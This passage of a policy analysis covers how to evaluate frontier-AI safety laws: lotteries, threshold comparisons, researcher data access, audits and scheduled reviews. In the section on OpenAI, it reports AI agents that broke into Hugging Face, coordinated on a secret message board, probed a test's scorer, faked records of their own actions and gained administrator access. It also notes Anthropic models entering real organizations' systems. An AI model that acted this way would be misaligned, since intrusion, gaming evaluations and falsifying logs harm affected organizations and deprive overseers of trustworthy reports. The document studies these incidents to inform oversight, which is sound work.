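The same researchers later studied a true lottery in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023). From 1999 to 2014, OSHA ran a program that targeted workplaces with high injury rates. Each year the agency made a primary list of about 3,500 workplaces with the highest rates and a secondary list of about 7,000 with the next highest. Many local offices couldn't inspect every workplace on a list, so they entered the number of inspections they could manage, and software chose the workplaces at random. OSHA didn't tell workplaces they were on a list until an inspector arrived, so they had no reason to prepare.

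*A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, covers 13,251 workplaces. Workplaces chosen by lottery for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries over four years than those not chosen. The p-value for this main outcome, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if inspections had no effect, was 0.07, so even a randomized trial of this size narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

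Many workplaces in the comparison group were inspected later, which reduced the difference in injuries between the groups. By the end of the fourth year after the draw year, the program had inspected 78% of the workplaces chosen in the lottery and 28% of the others. Because that gap is only 50 percentage points, if an inspection cut injuries by 8%, the lottery would show a difference of about 4%. A trial of AI rules would have the same weakness if companies in the comparison group adopted the rule voluntarily.

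Johnson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. They also found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors to the workplaces where they would prevent the most. This is a useful estimate of the downside of randomization, though the researchers needed data from the random inspections to work out which workplaces those were.

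The evaluation was cheap because OSHA and others had already collected the data. *A Low-Cost RCT of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* (2014), which describes the plan for the study, puts its cost at about $153,000. OSHA spent about that much on every 45 inspections, at about $3,400 each.

Other studies generally find that inspections reduce injuries, but their estimates of the reduction differ. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* combined twelve publications and found a 25% lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces, with an interval of 3% to 43%. The results varied far more than chance would explain. The two more recent studies in the review showed a reduction of about 11%, which is closer to the estimates from random inspections.

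### The case for varying laws on purpose

In *Toward a Culture of Persistent Regulatory Experimentation and Evaluation*, Greenstone (2009) argues that legislators should write statutes so that evaluators can test them. They could start a rule on a small scale, let states try different rules, or apply a rule to everyone above an objective score. He also wants governments to pay for independent evaluations and publish the data. Without these steps, he says, governments assess most rules only before adopting them, when they know least about the effects.

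Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin (2011), in *Randomizing Law*, propose that governments randomly assign people, companies or places to different legal rules. They note that past policy experiments have mostly tested social services or the treatment of offenders, and have almost never varied the duties of ordinary companies. They also suggest "self-executing" experiments, whose results automatically determine the law. For example, legislators who disagree about AI audits could adopt a trial that makes audits permanent if they improve safeguards by a stated amount and ends them otherwise. Both sides might accept the trial because each expects the results to support its position.

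An essay in Lawfare similarly argues that experiments could make technology policy less polarized, since legislators fight harder over rules that may last a generation. By contrast, the Technology Policy Institute's *Why Policy Experiments Never End* argues that an experiment creates interest groups, each of which publicizes the evidence that suits it, so the evaluation turns into another negotiation. A self-executing clause would make such negotiation harder, but lobbyists could still ask legislators to amend the clause before the results arrive.

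A more basic objection is that a lottery is unfair. If it places one AI developer under a rule and exempts its rival, only the first bears the cost of complying, and the public may be less protected from the second. Greenstone replies that governments often can't afford to apply a program to everyone, and that a lottery is then the fairest way to choose participants because it is transparent and free of political influence. He adds that nobody knows a rule's benefits before testing it.

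His argument about limited budgets works well for inspections but much less well for the duty to publish a safety plan, because California can apply that duty to seven developers for almost as little money as to three. Legislators would have to exempt four companies solely to learn about the law's effects. Toffel accepts that such trials may require a government to delay a program at some of the places that need it most. His co-author Levine told Blanding, "It's costly to learn, but it's more costly to be ignorant." Whether this is true of an AI rule depends on how much legislators would learn from the trial and how dangerous the delay would be.

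A lottery could also face legal challenges. American courts usually accept economic rules that treat similar companies differently if the government has a rational reason, and finding out whether a rule works would probably qualify. But courts can overturn agency decisions they consider arbitrary, and a company might argue that a lottery is arbitrary by definition. Abramowicz and colleagues think administrative law should allow agencies to randomize. The safest approach is for legislators to authorize the lottery in the statute. California did this for workplace inspections but not in SB 53.

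### The start dates that AI laws have now

AI laws already have staggered start dates, though legislators didn't choose them for research.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | EU duties for new general-purpose AI models |
| January 1, 2026 | California's SB 53 |
| August 2, 2026 | The European Commission's power to enforce the EU duties |
| January 1, 2027 | New York's RAISE Act; Illinois's law, including yearly disclosure statements |
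| August 2, 2027 | EU deadline for models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| January 1, 2028 | Illinois's duties to publish a framework and have yearly outside audits |

The New York date comes from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, and the Illinois dates come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

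California's law starts first, but the other states don't provide a comparison group of similar developers that are not yet covered by any law. The rules apply to companies, and the three states cover nearly the same ones. Latham & Watkins point out that the thresholds for computing power and revenue are materially identical, so a developer covered in California will almost certainly be covered in Illinois if it operates there. When New York's law takes effect, it will mostly add duties for developers that California has regulated for a year.

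Comparing places instead of companies wouldn't help. A factory injury happens in one state, but a developer offers the same model with the same safeguards in Chicago and Dallas. If the developer runs one safety program worldwide, a rule in one state changes its conduct in every state. In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Dunne (2026) expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, as many companies did with the EU's privacy law. Latham & Watkins also expects existing compliance programs to meet most of Illinois's requirements with modest adjustments.

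Companies also know the dates in advance, unlike the workplaces on OSHA's lists. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one. This is good advice for a company, but any improvements resulting from the trial would count as part of the baseline.

Evaluators also can't use the start dates to separate a law's effect from the effects of other events in the same months, such as the Hugging Face intrusion or the release of a more capable model.

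Staggered start dates might still reveal the effect of a narrow rule on an outcome that responds quickly. For example, if developers that had been reporting incidents to California after 12 days began reporting them after three days in January 2027, New York's shorter deadline would be the most likely explanation. Even this comparison would need more reports than California's narrow definition of an incident is likely to produce. The opportunity for such comparisons may also be brief, because a draft federal bill described by Dunne would turn the states' approach into a single national framework and preempt other state laws.

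### Seven developers and 35 assignments

Legislators could instead create a comparison group deliberately. Imagine that they choose three of seven developers by lot to start a year before the other four. The number of ways to choose the three is

7! / (3! × 4!) = 35

At the end of the year, researchers rank all seven on an indicator they chose in advance, such as how long an expert needs to defeat each developer's safeguards. The best possible result for the law is that the three early developers take the top three places. If the law made no difference, each of the 35 assignments would be equally likely to match those places, so this would happen by luck with probability

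1/35 ≈ 0.029

This is the smallest one-sided p-value the trial can produce, however large the differences between the companies. "One-sided" means the researchers test only whether the law helped. If they also test whether it did harm, they must count the opposite extreme too, and the smallest p-value becomes 2/35, or about 0.057. That is above the usual limit of 0.05, so a two-sided test could never produce a statistically significant result.

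The logic comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher, whose example Abramowicz and colleagues retell. A woman said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. Fisher proposed giving her eight cups in random order, four of each kind. There are 70 ways to choose four cups out of eight, so someone who was only guessing would have a 1 in 70 chance of getting them all right. In a trial of an AI law, the smallest possible p-value likewise depends heavily on the number of developers.

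| Developers | Start early | Possible assignments | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 3 | 35 | 0.029 |
| 8 | 4 | 70 | 0.014 |

If only two developers are covered, as CSIS estimated, the trial is no more informative than a coin toss.

Even with seven developers, the result is statistically significant only if the three early developers take the top three places. If one of them finishes fourth instead of third, the one-sided p-value doubles to 0.057, above the usual 0.05 threshold. If developers' scores follow a bell curve and the law improves a developer's score by one standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between a developer and the average, the early developers would take the top three places only about 20% of the time. If the law improved scores by two standard deviations, they would do so about 56% of the time. The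 trial would therefore probably fail to detect a large effect of one standard deviation, and might well fail to detect one twice that size.

Researchers would also have to avoid checking several outcomes. If they tested each of the eight indicators in the previous section separately, and the indicators were independent, a law with no effect would still produce at least one perfect result about 21% of the time.

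If the law would halve a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe per developer, delaying it by a year for four developers would raise the chance of a catastrophe by about 2 percentage points. That risk is hard to justify for a trial that would usually fail to detect the law's benefit. The delay would be harmless if the law had no effect, but legislators presumably expect a safety law to work.

### Randomizing something smaller than a company

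The better option is to apply the law to every developer and randomize details of how the state carries it out. Each developer then contributes many observations, and researchers can compare the same company under different conditions.

A state with yearly audits, such as Illinois, could randomly choose the month of each developer's audit. With seven developers and twelve months, there are 12^7, or about 36 million, possible schedules, so the number of schedules would no longer limit how small the p-value could be. Researchers could compare the months just after an audit with the months just before one, using records such as the share of planned safety tests that a developer ran on time. This would identify the short-term effect of a recent audit. It wouldn't show what developers would do without audits, because all of them would know that one was coming. Levine's study had the same limitation.

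Choosing audit months at random would reduce safety only slightly, since every developer would still be audited each year. The main danger is a long gap between audits. A developer that drew January one year and December the next would go 23 months without an audit, but the state could prevent this by setting a maximum gap of, say, 15 months. Short notice would also make audits more realistic because developers would have less time to prepare, which is why OSHA inspectors arrive unannounced.

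Outside testing of models and safeguards is the closest equivalent to workplace inspections, because testers can't examine everything. A state could list each developer's models and main safeguards, choose half at random for testing, and tell the developer what the testers found. A year later, testers would examine both halves in the same way. The difference in safeguard strength between the halves would measure the effect of outside testing.

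This needs far less data than a study of catastrophes. Suppose that experts can defeat 50% of untested safeguards within 40 hours, and that earlier testing cuts this to 25%. The sample-size formula used earlier for catastrophes gives

n = 7.85 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.5 − 0.25)² ≈ 55 safeguards per group

That is 110 safeguards in total, or about 16 per developer. However, developers would probably also apply what they learned to their other safeguards, which would be good for safety but would make the two groups more alike and hide part of the effect. Testing separate product lines might reduce this problem.

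Delay could do harm here if the lottery passed over a weak safeguard on a very dangerous model, so the state should test the most dangerous models every time and draw lots only for the rest. California's Labor Code does much the same by requiring inspections of everyone on the primary list and random ones on the secondary list. Including random tests would then only modestly reduce the number of flaws found. If a targeted test finds two serious flaws on average and a random test finds one, 100 targeted tests would find 200 flaws, while 80 targeted and 20 random ones would find 180. In exchange, the state would learn whether testing works and whether it is targeting the right models. Random tests would also give a fair estimate of how strong the average safeguard is, which tests chosen by companies can't do.

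A state could randomly vary the incident report form that developers fill in. One version might ask only for a short description, while another also asks for severity, cause and the safeguards that failed. Researchers could then compare how long each version takes to complete and how often two officials who read the same report agree on how serious the event was. This would show how the form affects the quality of information, but almost nothing about whether companies became safer.

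There are too few critical safety incident reports for such a trial, but seven developers sending quarterly summaries of internal-use risk would produce 28 a year. The state could instead randomize the readers, by asking 60 officials to grade the same past incidents in different formats. The trial would pose almost no risk to safety as long as both forms contain the facts needed for an emergency response. New York might be able to run it without new legislation, because the state's rulemaking power covers additional reporting requirements, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

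A threshold can create a comparison group without a lottery, because companies just above it may closely resemble companies just below it. Greenstone gives the example of Superfund, the US program that cleans up toxic waste sites. When it began, regulators scored 690 sites from 0 to 100 for danger and made the 400 that scored above 28.5 eligible for cleanup. Researchers could then compare house prices near sites that narrowly qualified with prices near sites that narrowly missed. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2017) used OSHA's injury-rate cut-off in the same way. It estimated that an inspection prevented about 1.6 injuries per 100 full-time workers, counting only injuries that led to missed work, restricted work or a job transfer.

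SB 53's revenue and computing thresholds could serve as similar cut-offs. Comparing developers just above and just below the revenue threshold could in principle show the effect of the duties that apply only to large developers, such as publishing a framework. But Superfund had hundreds of sites and OSHA had thousands of workplaces, while there may be no more than one or two frontier developers with revenue near $500 million, which is too few to estimate an effect reliably.

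The computing threshold is more promising if the unit of comparison is a model. A developer has to publish a transparency report for a model trained with just over 10^26 operations but not for one trained with just under. Researchers could compare how much testing the same developer discloses for each, which would identify the law's effect on documents and perhaps on practice. But there are still few such models, and developers can stop training just short of the threshold. OSHA's cut-offs were hard to aim for because they changed every year, whereas California's is fixed in the statute. The EU's rules also cover models on both sides of the threshold.

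Using an existing threshold adds no safety risk because it doesn't delay any of the law's requirements. Raising the threshold to enlarge the comparison group would add risk because it would remove protections from models the law now covers. California could improve the comparison more safely by asking developers to report the computing power and basic safety tests of models slightly below the threshold. Researchers now have to estimate which models those are.

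## Outside access to company data under the EU Digital Services Act and the AI laws

Random audits and tests help evaluators only if someone outside the companies can examine the results. AI developers hold nearly all the relevant records, and neither SB 53 nor New York's final law gives researchers a right to see them. The European Union has created such a right for online platforms. Article 40 of its 2022 Digital Services Act (DSA) lets researchers request internal data from the largest social networks, marketplaces and search engines.

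### How a researcher gets data under Article 40

The right covers services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Suppose a sociologist at a German university wants to know whether a video app's new recommendation settings reduced the number of teenagers who see videos about self-harm. The process is roughly:

1. The sociologist applies to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the DSA. The German coordinator can make an initial assessment, but the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the decision. For many large platforms, that country is Ireland.
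2. The coordinator vets the sociologist, who must belong to a university or other noncommercial research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding and be able to keep the data secure. Applicants must also promise to publish their results free of charge.
3. The coordinator checks the purpose. The research must help people understand systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to minors or elections, or assess the "adequacy, efficiency and impacts" of what platforms do about them. The sociologist must also show that the project needs this data for this period.
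4. If the application passes, the coordinator sends the platform a "reasoned request" with a deadline.
5. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on only two grounds: that it doesn't have the data, or that access would create significant vulnerabilities in its security or in the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the coordinator has 15 days to decide.
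6. The sociologist gets access under conditions that match the sensitivity of the data. For very sensitive data, this may mean working in a secure computing environment and taking away only the results. The coordinator can end the access of a researcher who stops meeting the conditions.

A platform can object to a request, but it can't choose the researcher or the question. Researchers can request data to measure whether a platform's protections work, as well as to find new dangers. An AI law would also need to allow requests for measuring protections if legislators wanted researchers to evaluate the law.

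Article 40 has a separate, simpler route for data that anyone can see on a platform, such as public posts. Researchers apply directly to the platform, and they may work for a nonprofit instead of a university.

### The first year of vetted access

The detailed rules for nonpublic data took effect on October 29, 2025. A coordinator has up to 80 working days to decide on an application, so someone who applied on the first day might have waited until late February 2026, or late March if the platform objected. The platform then had to prepare the data and the researcher had to analyze it, so it's too early to judge vetted access by its published studies. Figures on applications, refusals and waiting times would be more informative for now, but no public series appears to combine them for all the coordinators.

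The best-known enforcement cases concern the simpler route, access to public data. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get this data. In December 2025, almost two years after opening its case against X, the Commission fined the company €120 million for three violations, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. If platforms resist sharing posts that anyone can read, AI companies may well resist sharing their internal logs, so a right of access needs a regulator that can enforce it quickly.

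The EU's AI law lets the Commission demand documents and evaluate models, but it has no equivalent of Article 40, so independent researchers have no such right. The American state laws limit what officials can do with the information they receive. Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some of these laws restrict the sharing of companies' internal-use assessments, which they consider one of the most likely sources of information relevant to national security.

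### What the Illinois audit will cover

Illinois comes closest to giving outsiders access to company data. From January 1, 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. A company that qualifies later has 90 days to hire one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*.

According to the law firm Cooley, the auditor must judge whether the company has substantially complied with the law, assess its internal controls and governance, identify any material deviations, and recommend improvements where appropriate. The auditor must have relevant expertise, be free of certain conflicts of interest, and follow generally accepted auditing standards.

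The law also contains access and retention requirements for audits, according to LegiScan's abstract of the bill, *IL SB0315*. Public documents alone wouldn't be enough for an auditor to find out whether a company followed its framework. The auditor would also need records of the tests the company ran and of how staff decided to release each model.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted version, and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. The law exempts specified information from public records requests, so outsiders probably cannot get the redacted passages from the state.

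These audits will provide the independent check that SB 53 lacks. But an auditor asks whether a company complied with the law, and an evaluator asks what the company would have done without it. In this invented example, two companies' plans each call for 20 safety tests a year:

| | Tests run in the year before the law | Tests run in the first year under the law | Likely audit finding |
|---|---|---|---|
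| Company A | 19 | 20 | Full compliance |
| Company B | 4 | 15 | Material deviations |

An auditor would praise company A and criticize company B, even though the law can hardly have changed A's conduct and may have led B to run 11 more tests. Legislators who saw only the audit findings might conclude that the law had succeeded at A and failed at B. The 11 extra tests may also have a cause other than the law, such as a frightening incident at a competitor.

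In Illinois, companies' duty to publish a framework starts on the same day as the audit requirement, so the first audits won't provide a baseline unless someone asks for one. The state could invite auditors to record how many of the same tests each company ran in 2027. This would take little extra work, because the auditor would already be reviewing the company's test records.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, raises a more basic doubt about audits. Cotra thinks AI companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and tell good evaluators from overly friendly ones. Such evidence is close to what an evaluator of a law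 needs. But verification is still worth having, because vague plans contain some specific promises, and a law's effect on company practice depends partly on whether companies keep them.

### Six days at OpenAI

Without a legal right to company data, outsiders depend on what companies agree to show them. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the company let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is unusually open about the terms. The researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in July and August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

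The agreement limited them to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test had contributed. Six of the seven resembled questions on a list METR had published for such investigations. OpenAI requested the one about the test. The agreed period ran from June 26 to July 13. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives it as July 7 to 13, the period that nearly all the transcripts come from.

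Within those limits, the investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had used a secret message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' activity seemed aimed more at working out how the test's automatic scorer worked than at stealing the answers. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked records of their own actions, though only on a small scale.

These findings depended on the investigators' ability to ask for more data. The original plan was for a two-day visit. For the first two visits, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that could easily have missed agents that did something else. For the third, it added 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to a transcript. They concluded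 that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Any law on data access should allow a check like this, because otherwise a researcher can't tell whether a company has handed over a representative set of records.

The investigators couldn't rule out that the agents had deleted messages from the message board, because the agents had gained administrator permissions on its host system by July 19, a day before OpenAI copied the board's contents. The investigators also couldn't run the main model involved. The transcripts were so long that they relied on AI agents to read most of them. These readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators weren't confident they would have noticed if it had misled them.

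The larger limitation for evaluating a law is that the investigators had agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how well the company investigated and responded, how the behavior arose in training, or whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. An evaluator of SB 53 would want to know whether OpenAI followed its own framework and whether its staff responded properly to the early warnings. The agreed period excluded the late May warnings, and although it included the June 27 alert, none of the seven questions covered the company's response. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI told Mission Local that the researchers did a good job but that their report hardly discussed OpenAI's "organizational failures".

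Negotiated access also affects how investigators write. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information except the basic terms of the engagement. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, while the private version had over 100.

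METR wants future investigators to have deeper access, including the ability to search a model's training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behavior changes.

### What METR could publish about Anthropic

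METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times in 2026, on varying terms. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, METR read an unredacted report on one model and agreed that the risk was very low. METR based its confidence partly on several weeks of use without a major incident, which is fairly weak evidence about rare disasters.

In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers had seen five passages missing from the public version and had received answers to more than two dozen questions. Readers of the public version therefore couldn't fully check METR's reasons for finding the argument weak. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave so much evidence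 out of the public report.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on a single internal document. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe rather than because the safeguards were good. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Evaluators of a safety plan law need facts like this, but the public has to rely on METR's account of this one.

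*Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that Anthropic began giving METR staff employee-level access to internal systems in mid-October. The arrangement covers six people and gives Anthropic no veto over the publication of their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

A company that loses its veto can still redact evidence. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists some of what METR saw but couldn't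 describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of forecasts and bottlenecks.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Outsiders can examine part of the reasoning, because METR published its estimate that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But outsiders can't check how the redacted evidence affected METR's conclusion.

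Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, which it could do because it had granted access voluntarily. Safety computing is one of the indicators with very little public data, and METR had been close to obtaining that data from Anthropic.

Still, access let METR question Anthropic's judgment on a matter central to safety plans. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. That conclusion would have been much harder for an outsider to reach from the public report alone.

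Preparing data for outsiders can also reveal mistakes in a company's own count. Anthropic had tried to find every case in which its models entered real organizations' systems, and had reported three. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, it noticed a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

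### Terms for an access clause

Legislators could combine Article 40's procedure with what METR and Redwood learned in practice. A workable clause might contain these terms:

| Term | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Common data fields | Large developers record the same facts about tests, incidents and agent-hours, in a format that an agency sets |
| Retention | Companies keep incident logs for ten years, other logs of tests and internal agents for one year, and a random 1% of those other logs for ten years |
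| Research environment | Researchers work on secure computers that a public body controls, and take out only results that staff have checked |
| Vetting | A public agency approves the researchers and their questions |
| Good-faith protection | Companies may not sue researchers or close their accounts for work that follows the approved plan |
| Publication | Researchers may publish after a 30-day security review, and the agency settles disputes over redactions |
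| Earlier records | Companies preserve the records they already have from the year before the law passed |

Researchers can compare companies only if they record the same fields. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already accepted some coordination by taking part in a pilot assessment covering the same four weeks for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. For each incident, the fields could include several facts that Arnold and Llerena found missing from public accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion, such as what incentives the task gave the model and how the model's safeguards differed from those of public products. For each planned test, the fields should include whether the company ran it and whether the result changed a decision.

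The retention periods are based on how long incidents can take to discover. Anthropic discovered its January incident in August, so a company that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the evidence. A random sample is enough for studying common behavior. If a company has 481 million transcripts, a 1% sample contains about 4.8 million, and a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 transcripts would appear in it about 480 times. But the sample would have only about a 4% chance of including any of Anthropic's four serious cases, so companies should keep the logs of every known incident.

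The agency that vets researchers should also check for conflicts of interest, including job negotiations. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of METR's November team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Requiring both steps would be a sensible minimum. AI safety is a small field, so an agency that excluded everyone with any connection to a developer might have few experts left.

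Legal protection matters because companies sometimes sue their critics. In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had collected posts from the platform for research critical of it. A federal judge dismissed the case the next year, but even a lawsuit that a small research group wins may cost more than it can afford. The protection should not extend to researchers who leak data or ignore the approved plan.

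METR's agreements with Anthropic already let METR disclose that redactions exist and whether its findings depend on them. A law should also require the researchers to deposit the unredacted version with the agency. A later evaluator with permission could then check the reasoning, and the agency could release passages once they were no longer sensitive.

Lawmakers can most easily forget to include a term covering earlier records, which cannot be recovered once companies delete them. The duty to preserve records should begin when the law passes instead of when it takes effect, since companies may otherwise delete or change them in between. SB 53 has been in force for almost a year, but California could still order companies to keep whatever records they have from 2025, without asking them to reconstruct data they never collected.

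### Trade secrets, security and cost

Companies' main objection will be that researchers could expose trade secrets. The concern is serious because details of how a company trains its models could be worth billions of dollars to a competitor. But how much must stay secret depends on the research question. Anthropic redacted heavily when METR studied the speed of its research. It redacted nothing when Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed its case about misalignment, although that review was lighter and based on one document. An evaluator of a safety plan law mostly needs dates, test results and records of safeguards, and can usually do without training methods. Where an evaluator does need them, the law could copy the DSA and let a company object if it proposes another way to answer the question.

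Security is a stronger objection, because a collection of agent logs would contain working attacks on real software. The research environment should hold no model weights and have no internet connection, and researchers should not publish technical details until the affected companies have fixed the flaws. The environment would also need its own AI models to read the logs, preferably from a developer other than the one under study. A central store would still be an attractive target, so it may be safer for each company to host its own data on isolated computers that the public body controls.

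Storing 481 million transcripts would probably cost only about $4,000 a month. If the average transcript has 100,000 tokens, at about four bytes each, they would take up around 190 terabytes, and cloud storage typically costs $20 per terabyte per month. Reading them would cost more. A $400,000 bill for AI analysis, like the one in the OpenAI inquiry, would be 0.08% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, so repeating it each year at seven companies would require about four full-time researchers. Illinois already charges large developers fees and assessments, and a similar charge could pay for this work without making researchers depend on the company they are studying.

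A legal right of access might also make companies less helpful. OpenAI invited its investigators back twice and raised their usage limits tenfold, and no statute could have required its staff to be so forthcoming. The disputes over public data in Europe suggest that a company facing a compulsory request might let its lawyers answer every question as narrowly as possible. Legislators should therefore still allow voluntary investigations and use the legal right to guarantee a minimum level of access. That minimum should include the questions a company is least likely to volunteer to answer, such as whether it followed its own plan and how it responded to the first warnings.

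## Scheduled legislative review in California and the European Union

Good records and outside researchers help legislators only if someone has to consider the results. A scheduled review requires a public body to assess a law by a date set in that law, and to report or recommend changes. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all have review clauses in their AI laws, but most cover only narrow questions, and none requires legislators to respond. California's government reconsidered SB 53 in 2026 because of a series of incidents, before the first scheduled review was due.

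### The review clauses in force

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to "assess recent evidence and developments" every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The department must then recommend whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It has to consider, among other things, which thresholds other governments use, whether a company can tell in advance that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify this. The law doesn't require the department to consider whether companies follow their frameworks or whether the law has reduced any risk.

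The department might also lack the evidence for a broader review, because Cal OES doesn't have to share its incident reports and can't freely share the internal-use summaries.

The definitions are still worth reviewing. Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that the computing threshold would miss the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, even though US government testing indicated that they were far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar American models. More efficient training could also bring dangerous models below the threshold. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust the definitions, but legislators replaced that power with the department's yearly report, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The report's recommendations therefore take effect only if the Legislature passes another bill, and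 the Legislature doesn't have to respond to them.

The public can at least check whether a report has been filed, because California keeps an online register of the reports that agencies must file, with due dates and filing dates. One entry, the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, covers the plan that SB 53 requires for CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster. It lists a due date of January 1, 2027, and no filing date yet.

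The New York State Legislature wrote a broader clause. From January 1, 2028, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services must report each year on incidents, other developments, and any updates it recommends to the law as a whole. The report goes to the governor, the majority, and the minority leaders of both chambers, so it will reach a party with no stake in defending the law. The office has rulemaking power and developers pay its costs, so it can carry out some of its recommendations itself. But it also administers the law, so it may be reluctant to report that its own work has made no difference.

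Illinois's emergency management agency must prepare yearly reports, according to LegiScan's summary of the law. Starting in 2028, audits will give the agency a source of evidence that California and New York lack.

The EU's AI Act schedules several reviews. Every year, the European Commission must assess whether to amend the lists of prohibited AI practices and of high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, according to the European Commission's *Article 112*. By August 2, 2028, and every four years after that, it must report on whether supervision and governance need to improve. For the broadest review, due by August 2, 2029, *Article 112* requires a report on the whole Act, including how enforcement is organized. National authorities must give the Commission the information it requests, and the Commission must propose amendments if necessary. The duty to propose amendments is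 the strongest duty to act in any of the four laws, though the Commission itself decides whether they are necessary.

| Law | Who reviews | First report | What the review covers | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Department of Technology | By January 1, 2027, then yearly | Three definitions | Nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | From January 1, 2028, yearly | Incidents, developments and updates to the law | Nobody |
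| Illinois's SB 315 | Emergency management agency, with the Attorney General | Yearly; the law takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Not specified in the bill's summary | Nobody named in the summary |
| EU AI Act, yearly review | European Commission | Published May 22, 2026 | Prohibited practices and high-risk uses | The Commission, if it finds amendments necessary |
| EU AI Act, full review | European Commission | By August 2, 2029, then every four years | The whole Act | The Commission, if it finds amendments necessary |

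### The first European review

The Commission's first yearly assessment is the only review completed so far under any of these clauses. If "once a year" means that the first assessment was due within a year of the AI Act's entry into force in August 2024, it was almost ten months late. Other work required by the Act has also been late. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the code of practice for general-purpose AI came out in July 2025 instead of May, and that by the summer of 2026 the Commission still hadn't finished guidance on serious incidents that was due in August 2025.

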